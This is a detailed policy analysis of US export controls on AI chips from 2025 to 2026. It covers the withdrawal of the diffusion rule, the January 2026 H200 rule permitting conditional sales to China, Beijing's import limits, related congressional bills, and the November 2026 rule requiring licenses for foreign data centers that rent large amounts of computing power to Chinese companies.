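The administration announced its decision on May 13, 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks, quotes BIS as saying that the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, noted that the change opened the way to cooperation on AI with countries that the rule would have limited.

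No replacement appeared that year. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March. Meanwhile, the diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether an agency could set a rule aside in this way without going through Congress. Commerce argued that its announcement was only the first step toward a formal repeal. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO accepted that the repeal was unfinished, but found that the blanket decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was final and was itself a rule. The law requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect.

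The long delay also created doubt about an older control. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to its subsidiary in a country like Malaysia. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that, for the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved this requirement from its original section into the worldwide license requirement, which BIS had said it would not enforce. Companies could therefore ask whether the older control had lapsed too.

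BIS answered on May 31, 2026, more than a year later, with guidance that the requirement still applied, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports. According to Quartz (2026), the question was whether Chinese companies had used the gap to get chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell through subsidiaries abroad. BIS told reporters that the requirement had been in place since 2023. That may be legally correct, but a seller who read the regulations together with the May 2025 announcement could reasonably have been unsure whether it applied.

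### What survived

BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the control on model weights and several license exceptions were removed. BIS kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. American export law therefore still applies to a chip made in Taiwan with American technology, wherever it is going, even if the sale needs no license.

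Countries still face different terms. The November rule restored the earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that BIS added these five because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sales there to qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports them. All five were in the middle group in 2025, as were Poland and Portugal, where most buyers now need no license.

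## The H200 rule of January 2026: sales to China with conditions

While the diffusion rule went unenforced, the Trump administration loosened the terms for chip sales to China. On December 8, 2025, the president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would deny licenses to export the chip to China. BIS carried out the decision in a rule published on January 15 (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters still need a license, but officials now review applications case by case if the chip falls below two performance limits and the exporter makes the required certifications.

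### The two limits

Under the regulation, a chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Some summaries mistakenly join the limits with "or", including the one in McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a critique from the Council on Foreign Relations. That would let a chip with any TPP qualify if its memory bandwidth were low enough.

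The table compares five chips with the limits, using the makers' published figures.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| Nvidia Rubin | Over 100,000 | Around 20,000 | Presumption of denial |

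The limits fit the MI325X most closely. AMD gives its speed as about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP about 20,920, or 0.4 percent below the limit. (The lower figure of 20,800 comes from rounding the speed to 2,600.) The H200 reaches only about three-quarters of each limit. BIS apparently set the limits to admit the best chip that each company had sold before its current generation. The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by 71 percent, and Rubin, which Nvidia had begun shipping by November 2026, exceeds it by much more.

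McGuire writes that the rule allows chips 13 times as powerful as those allowed before. That figure seems to compare a TPP of 21,000 with 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the 2023 rule could apply to a data-center chip. The H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, the best chip Nvidia had designed for China under the 2023 rule.

The bandwidth limit affects only the review of chips that already need a license. A chip too slow to meet the 2023 thresholds would not be subject to the limit, however fast its memory, though the H20 license requirement of April 2025 might cover the chip.

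### Through the United States first

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment directly from Taiwan to Shanghai would still face a presumption of denial, as would an H200 bound for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China. In the United States, a laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This route also has a legal advantage, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at about $27,000 each, so the tariff would be about $6,750 per chip if customs officials used that price. IAPS notes that the tariff announcement named only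 the H200 and the MI325X, which suggests that the administration did not expect to approve any other chips.

McGuire calls the ban on Chinese data centers abroad a "double-edged sword". It keeps Chinese companies from using American chips to compete with American cloud providers in other countries. But it also means that every chip sold under the policy will be in China, available for training and other sensitive work.

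### What the exporter certifies

Most of the rule consists of things that the exporter must promise, document or find out from the buyer.

| Certification | What it governs | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| An independent US laboratory will test every shipment | Specification | Read the laboratory's certificate |
| Exports will not exceed 50 percent of US sales | Quantity | Compare sales and customs records |
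| No US order will be delayed and no foundry capacity diverted | Supply | Examine order books, prices and factory allocations |
| The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use | Use and user | Inspect the site and the records of what ran there |
| The buyer screens remote users, and the exporter lists those from China and seven other places | User | Compare the list with the buyer's customer accounts |
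| Cloud operators will not pass trained weights to undisclosed users | Use | Trace which chips trained a model and who has copies |
| The exporter describes the site's physical security | Place | Visit the site |

BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by any method it considers appropriate. The rule does not require inspections in China or any record of the programs a buyer runs. The computer licenses of the 1990s could require more, at least on paper.

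The laboratory test is the easiest condition to verify. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the test there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. The laboratory chooses a sample from each batch and confirms the TPP, both bandwidths and the amount of memory in the package. The test would catch an exporter who shipped a faster chip under the wrong name, but the specifications of a mass-produced H200 were never much in doubt. Because the test happens before export, it cannot show what happens to the chip afterward.

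The conditions on use require a buyer that rents out the chips to keep military users, weapons programs and blacklisted organizations from using them over a network or getting remote access to any algorithm trained on them. A cloud company would thus have to screen people who use a chatbot trained on the chips as well as people who rent processors. The list of remote users covers users in China, so for a Chinese cloud provider it could include almost every customer, and it would be out of date within days.

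The condition on weights may be the hardest to apply. Unless BIS agrees, a cloud operator may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license. Alibaba often publishes the weights of its models, and read literally, the condition would stop it from doing so for a model trained on H200s. Enforcing this would mean finding out which chips Alibaba had used to train the model, and it owns many kinds.

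### The 50 percent cap

The rule's preamble describes the cap in terms of shipments, but the operative text counts TPP. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The count runs from when the product first went on sale to the license application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips and counting TPP give the same limit. If 2 million H200s have been shipped to American customers for domestic use, up to 1 million can be exported to China and Macau. The two limits could differ only if officials treated faster and slower versions as one product.

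Because the cap is half of American sales, it discourages designs made specially for China. A new chip like the H800 or the H20 would have no American buyers, so its cap would be zero. BIS also wrote in its summary of the rule that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

The cap is loose for the H200 itself. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the cap allows between 787,000 and 1 million chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimates almost 900,000. McGuire estimates about 1 million, and potentially another million H100s, because the cap applies to each product separately.

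Analysts disagree more about how this compares with China's own production. CNAS estimates that it is more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, and the Institute for Progress estimates about four times, adjusted for computing power. McGuire estimates that a million H200s would raise the computing power installed in China that year by 250 percent. Much of the difference presumably comes from guesses about Chinese output, which nobody outside the companies knows well. Even by the lowest estimate, American chips would be the main source of new AI computing power in China.

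### Whether H200s for China cost American buyers better chips

The rule forbids exports that would cause "any delay" to an American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. It also forbids the exporter from diverting factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. BIS did not explain how to test for either.

The Institute for Progress proposed a method in March 2026, and its best-known result is that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. The ratio follows from the memory. Both chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of eight layers known as HBM3e 8-Hi. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight:

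100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000

The B200 is much faster, so the loss in computing power exceeds China's gain:

(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,832) ≈ 1.7

The estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all. There was good short-run evidence for this, since all three major suppliers had sold out their capacity for 2026. The estimate also treats memory as the scarcest input. A B200 contains two large logic dies and an H200 only one, so if TSMC's wafers were the limit instead, the silicon from 100,000 H200s would make about 50,000 B200s. The loss in computing power would then be only about 1.1 times China's gain. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometer wafers was three times capacity. The H200 and B200 use an older process, but TSMC was converting some of that process's production lines to 3-nanometer.

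The third assumption is about who would have bought the B200s. The Institute for Progress notes that about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If American buyers would have got the same share of the B200s, they would lose about 56,000 of them for every 100,000 H200s, and buyers in other countries would lose the rest. In early March, Nvidia reportedly moved H200 production capacity to its Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, which is some direct evidence of the trade-off.

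None of this applies to chips that Nvidia had already made. At the end of 2025 it held about 700,000 H200s, and few customers outside China were buying them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Institute for Progress found only weak public evidence that selling this stock to China would deprive Americans of anything.

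It did not rule the possibility out. The median price of renting an H200 on demand had risen over 2025 from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour, so the chips were still useful. Online prices for American buyers were $30,000 to $34,000, and some might have bought at the $27,000 offered to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress would count it as a diversion if even one American customer wanted a chip at the Chinese price and couldn't get it. That is a demanding standard, though the words "any delay" support it. BIS would need to see private contracts to apply it, and the institute drew up questions for officials to ask.

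McGuire argues that a faithful reading of the rule would block most or all exports. That seems right for newly made chips, but it is less convincing for existing stock, which was large enough to supply most of what the cap allowed.

### Washington approves and Beijing holds back

By January 2026 Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. By May, American officials had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. This was close to the most that the cap was thought to allow, and more than 17 times the three-year quota that the diffusion rule would have given a country like India or Poland.

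On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had its own limits on who could import the chips, how many, and for what uses.

According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could apply for limited quantities of the chips to train models. Total approvals might stay below 200,000 chips. For inference, Beijing wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first.

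China also divided chips by use, in a way that suited its own industry. Chinese chips were good enough to run many models but lagged in training, so Chinese officials let in American chips only for training. Training was the use that most worried Washington, so American officials had had the most reason to refuse the H200 sales that Beijing was willing to accept.

The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American license was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the chips were to remain in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

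Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Others bought through intermediaries, and the shortage pushed up prices. At the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. The eight chips would have cost $216,000 at the licensed price.

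On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion revenue. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the company's new chair as saying "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

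The figures for sales and storage are hard to reconcile. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 89,000 chips, while the 600,000 chips reportedly in storage would be worth about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stored chips as sales, or Reuters' sources overestimated the stockpile. If the 600,000 figure is right, that many usable chips were in storage in autumn 2026 during a worldwide shortage. About 250,000 of the H200s that Nvidia had available for China came from new production in early 2026. Making them could have delayed nearly 190,000 B200s, based on the Institute for Progress' ratio.

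Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker than the H200 and comply with the export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion. The older approach of selling chips that fit under the limits was producing far larger orders than the new licenses.

### Whether the sales were a good idea

The administration defended the sales much as it had defended those of the H20. According to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, it argued that the earlier restrictions had helped Chinese competitors. BIS added that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Nvidia called the rule "a thoughtful balance that is great for America", as quoted in Moretti's *U.S. chip policy on China* (2026), published in the Chinese state weekly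 Beijing Review. In April, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they were worse, so the American ban had furthered Beijing's goal. ITIF also noted that the H200 belonged to a design family from 2022, and that Nvidia had since moved on to Blackwell and would soon move on to Rubin.

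Events in 2026 supported ITIF's view of what Beijing wanted, but they gave less support to the conclusion that the United States should therefore sell. As with the H20, Beijing replaced the American restrictions with its own, so Chinese chip designers kept most of their protection. Demand was still real, and at $27,000 each, the approved chips would have been worth almost $24 billion. McGuire's description of the commercial gains as "modest" therefore fits Nvidia's actual sales better than its potential ones.

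McGuire's more serious objection is that the conditions are hard to enforce. The most likely buyers were cloud and AI companies with documented ties to China's armed forces and security services, and the Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". Being on that list does not by itself make a company a military end user under export law, so BIS could lawfully approve Tencent, and it did. But an exporter who certifies that Tencent will keep the armed forces off its servers is relying on Tencent's word, and McGuire doubts that the Commerce Department could ever prove such a certification knowingly false. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions as difficult to audit.

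BIS could at least have used the application stage to ask hard questions. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals, which would leave them less time for careful case-by-case review.

McGuire also worries that the rule sets a precedent. If the government applied the same formula to Blackwell chips a year later, China could buy half as many as American customers do, which could mean 2.5 million GB300s. McGuire estimates that this would increase the computing power China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000 percent. The January rule does not provide for this, and its limits exclude Blackwell chips. But BIS wrote those limits without public comment and could raise them the same way.

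### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties had been working on their own limits. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it into its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December. The January rule kept the bill's central idea in its conditions on American supply, which McGuire says draw heavily on the bill. The bill's right of first refusal would have let an American buyer claim the chips directly, but the rule relies on a certification that leaves the exporter to judge whether any American buyer wants them.

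The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House in December 2025, would treat advanced chips somewhat like weapons by giving Congress a say in their sale. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing them for a country of concern, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by passing a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, so stopping a sale the administration wanted would usually take a two-thirds majority in both houses. The notice requirement would still force officials to explain each sale.

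*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (WBIW, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks got the act into the Senate's 2027 defense bill in July 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed to keep it in the final version. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The ban would temporarily address McGuire's concern about precedent.

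The negotiated text of the defense bill came out on December 8. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists three chip bills in it, and the GAIN AI Act is not among them. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report of December 9, the text still had to pass the House Rules Committee and final votes in both houses, which Bloomberg expected within days. Until then, the January rule remains in force, and Nvidia can apply to sell H200s to China whenever it and Beijing want sales to resume.

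## The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

American export controls have mostly dealt with who receives a chip, but a company can also use a chip by renting it over the internet from a data center. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent Blackwell chips in Indonesia that no seller could have shipped to it without a license. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for the chips that data centers abroad use to serve such customers on a large scale. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, and it exempts one kind of work, the recommendation software behind online shops and social media.

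### Why renting did not count as exporting

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking whether export law applied to companies that rent out computing capacity. BIS (2009) replied the following January that it did not. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted by the Japanese site Timewell). The processor stays where it is, and only data crosses the border. In November 2014 BIS (2014) took the same view of online storefronts where people use software without downloading it.

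This was a reasonable reading of a law about shipments. It mattered little until foreign data centers began renting out chips that the United States would not sell to China. In May 2023, CNAS (2023) announced a forthcoming post on controlling access to computing power for particular users and uses in China.

Older controls on use filled a small part of the gap. The supercomputer control that the government later cited against the H20 covered machines in China, but not a machine in Malaysia that a Chinese customer used remotely. Other controls covered exports, and some kinds of help from Americans, for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. On May 13, 2025, the day it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS issued guidance applying these controls to AI training. A seller might need a license to supply a foreign cloud company if the seller knew that the company would train a model for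 a Chinese customer to use for one of those purposes. The guidance did not cover a lab training a general-purpose chatbot, even if an army might later use the chatbot.

BIS could also have set conditions on remote access whenever it licensed chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, notes that BIS had not historically used this power. BIS did use it in the H200 licenses of 2026, which require Chinese buyers to screen their remote users.

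The gap allowed the Chinese company INF Tech, for example, to rent 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. The newsletter post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a fairly good idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but that cloud companies publish no comparable figure for rentals. If the companies keep one, they apparently do not share it with the US government either.

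The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimated that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips came from data centers in the United States and the rest from other countries, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole in it.

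### How section 744.24 works

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. BIS published it, but said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work and written the text. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, under an executive order.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen such an arrangement. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that BIS issued the control as an "interim final" rule, which let the agency skip the usual public comment beforehand.

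The rule regulates the chips in the data center and still does not treat renting computing power as an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. This includes subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places, and access through an intermediary. Officials review license applications case by case.

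Suppose a Norwegian company orders 5,000 H100s and has already agreed to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. If the seller knows this, it needs a license before shipping. If the Norwegian company instead agrees to the rental a year after delivery, it needs the license. Export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a country as a "transfer", even if nobody moves the item, so BIS can regulate a rental without abandoning its 2009 opinion. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier exemption for cloud services but does not entirely remove it.

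Morrison Foerster notes that the duty applies to whoever holds the chip, including people who had no part in the original sale. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of controlled American content does not apply. The control covers the chips in entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them, but not memory stacks sold separately. The H20 scores too low for 3A090, so a foreign data center could apparently rent out any number of H20s to Chinese companies without a license under this section.

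### What 12 million TPP buys

A volume is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72. By the company's published figures each chip has a TPP of about 40,000, so a rack has 2.88 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

The table compares some larger amounts with the threshold, counting Blackwell chips at 36,000 TPP, the lower figure for the B200.

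| Computing power | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance for a small buyer under the diffusion rule | 26.9 | 2.2 |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3 | 32.4 | 2.7 |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 | 6.9 |

The threshold covers the rentals that matter for training frontier models but not a start-up's rental of a few dozen chips. However, it limits computing speed, so it appears not to account for how long a customer rents. A Chinese lab that rented 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed it, but one that rented 700 for a year would not, despite getting about 255 times as much computation. A lab with 700 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about three times the original time.

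A customer might also split its rentals. The rule adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That should stop one operator from dividing a large contract among its own buildings. It may not stop a lab that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, none of which can see the total. Training a single model across those sites would be slow because the sites would exchange data over ordinary long-distance connections. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning would be much easier, since each site needs only a copy of the model and sends back text.

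Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from those that serve everyone else. It expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key subjects of public comment.

### The exception for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what a person will click on, watch or buy, and ranks the options accordingly. BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A customer could therefore rank videos without a license, but would need one to train a language model on the same chips in the same building.

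The exception has practical benefits because shopping and video apps need computers near their users to respond quickly, and Chinese companies run such apps in many countries. Without it, a data center in Thailand might need a license to run product recommendations for a Chinese-owned online shop. The exception is harder to justify on security grounds, because BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced computing, and a social network's recommender determines which posts people see.

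Telling a recommender from other software is harder. Older recommenders are fairly distinctive. They keep huge tables of numbers describing users and products, look up a few entries for each request and then do relatively little arithmetic. Demand for them follows users' waking hours. A large training run for a language model instead keeps the chips calculating at a steady, high rate for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them. But companies now also build recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and training one of these can look much like training a chatbot.

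| Evidence an operator or official could use | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's written statement | What the customer says it runs | The statement may be false or go out of date |
| Measurements of power, memory and network traffic | Whether the load resembles an older recommender | New recommenders resemble language models, and a customer can mix jobs |
| Comparison with the customer's app | Whether the app has enough users to need so many chips | The customer may use spare capacity for something else at night |
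| Program code and job logs | Which software ran | The customer can relabel jobs, and inspection exposes trade secrets and personal data |

Code and logs are the best evidence but the most intrusive to collect. In many cloud services, the customer installs its own software and encrypts its data, so the operator could not read them without changing the service. The computer licenses of the 1990s also allowed inspections of programs and logs, but by 1998 officials had stopped reviewing the logs.

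Mixed use makes compliance harder to check. Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s and uses 1,300 for recommendations and 700 for a chatbot. If only the chatbot counts, the company is below the threshold. It could mov another thousand chips to the chatbot each night and return them by morning, and an official who visited during the day would see nothing wrong. Most operators will probably ask for a written statement and check whether the customer has a popular app. That is weak evidence about how a company like ByteDance uses its chips, because it has very popular apps and also trains large AI models.

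### Licenses for five more countries

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS fears diversion, regardless of who the data center's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

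American officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, funneled at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choices and did not name Megaspeed as a reason. A license requirement gives officials a chance to examine a buyer before the chips leave, but smugglers can go elsewhere. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that he expected smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

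Under the exclusion for American-owned companies, Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license as long as its supplier filed monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for a license to get the same chips. BIS may trust American companies more, and it can punish them more easily, but the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage. Section 744.24 still applies to them, so an American operator in Malaysia needs a license before it provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese lab.

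### Existing contracts and old disputes

Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. If they don't, they "face future export restrictions". Because they must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, a slow review could interrupt a service that BIS would eventually have approved. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, which leaves BIS less than a month to make changes before the deadline.

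Operators had more reassurance in the spring. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes guidance from May 31, 2026, that allowed bona fide data centers to keep using their existing chips "until further notice" if they otherwise followed the regulations. The guidance also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

BIS and the industry may still disagree about whether some of those data centers needed licenses when they were built. Morrison Foerster writes that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The license requirement of November 2023 applies to chips destined "for" a company based in China, and the dispute could depend on what "for" means. An operator that rents out spare capacity by the hour is clearly not buying chips for one customer. But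 if a Malaysian company ordered 10,000 chips to fill a building that a Chinese company had leased for five years, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant. The operator could answer that it owned and ran the chips, and that BIS had told the industry since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to export law.

The operator's answer is strong for ordinary cloud services. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the earlier ones did not already cover rentals. The operator's answer is weaker if the tenant chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them.

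The most immediate effect on cloud contracts is legal work. Morrison Foerster advises operators to promptly review their customer checks, contracts and enforcement risk. In August, before BIS published the rule, Wang (2026) expected such limits to raise compliance requirements for cloud companies and data centers in Southeast Asia (*US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*).

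The rule's effect on Chinese labs depends largely on how many licenses BIS grants. Rogelberg cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, published about two weeks after the rule took effect, that large Chinese cloud companies will still double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029. If that forecast holds, the rule will have done more to change who approves the contracts than to reduce them. Labs that lose access can still use Chinese chips, rentals below the threshold, or data centers in the United States.

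### Data centers in the United States

A Chinese company can still rent any number of Blackwell chips in Virginia. Selling a chip to an American company for use in the United States is not an export, so section 744.24 does not apply. The Carnegie Endowment notes that this is true even if the buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that most of the computing power that Chinese companies use in the United States goes to ByteDance. It expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. At 36,000 TPP each, their combined performance would be 180 times the threshold for a data center abroad. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000 chips. Some of the chips may also serve TikTok's American business rather than an AI lab, and ByteDance owns only 19.9 percent of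 that business.

The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Chinese companies have preferred to rent computing power outside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. The November rule gives them a reason to rent in the United States despite that risk.

On January 12, 2026, the House passed a broader solution, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 to 22. It would extend export controls to cloud computing services. BIS could then regulate rentals themselves, probably including those in the United States, even if no chip was exported or transferred. The bill has not become law, and it is not among the three chip bills reportedly included in the December 8 text of the defense bill. By regulating chips abroad, the administration acted on most of the problem without waiting for Congress.

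### Whether the added coverage is worth the cost

If the 13 percent estimate is about right, as much as 87 percent of China's remote use of American chips takes place in countries where the new control applies. The share that needs a license will be smaller, because recommenders, smaller rentals and slower chips are exempt. Even so, the rule is a big change from the earlier policy, which covered almost none of this remote use. It also makes the controls more consistent, since before November a company could rent chips that it was not allowed to buy.

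The Carnegie Endowment sets out the case that leaving the cloud open let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept them as customers of American firms and preserved leverage for later. The point about leverage is a good one, because an operator can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, while nobody could recall the H800s once they were in China. But a lab that has downloaded its finished model keeps it even if it loses its account. Washington also seems to have seen less than the argument implies, if cloud companies did not even give the government totals. Officials may learn more from license applications, because operators will have to explain which Chinese companies want computing power and how much.

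The compliance costs fall heavily on operators outside the United States. BIS expects data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from an embargoed country. An operator with fewer than 758 H100s and no linked sites cannot exceed the threshold, but a larger one has to investigate every big customer, and the customers of any reseller, to find the few the rule covers. The large American cloud companies already have staff for this. A regional competitor may decide it is cheaper to turn away anyone with a Chinese investor, including some customers it could legally serve.

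Privacy is a smaller problem if operators check only who owns and pays for an account, as banks routinely do, but a serious one if they must also check what the account is used for. To confirm that a shopping app uses its chips to recommend products, an operator, and perhaps American officials, might need access to the app's code or data on its users' behavior.

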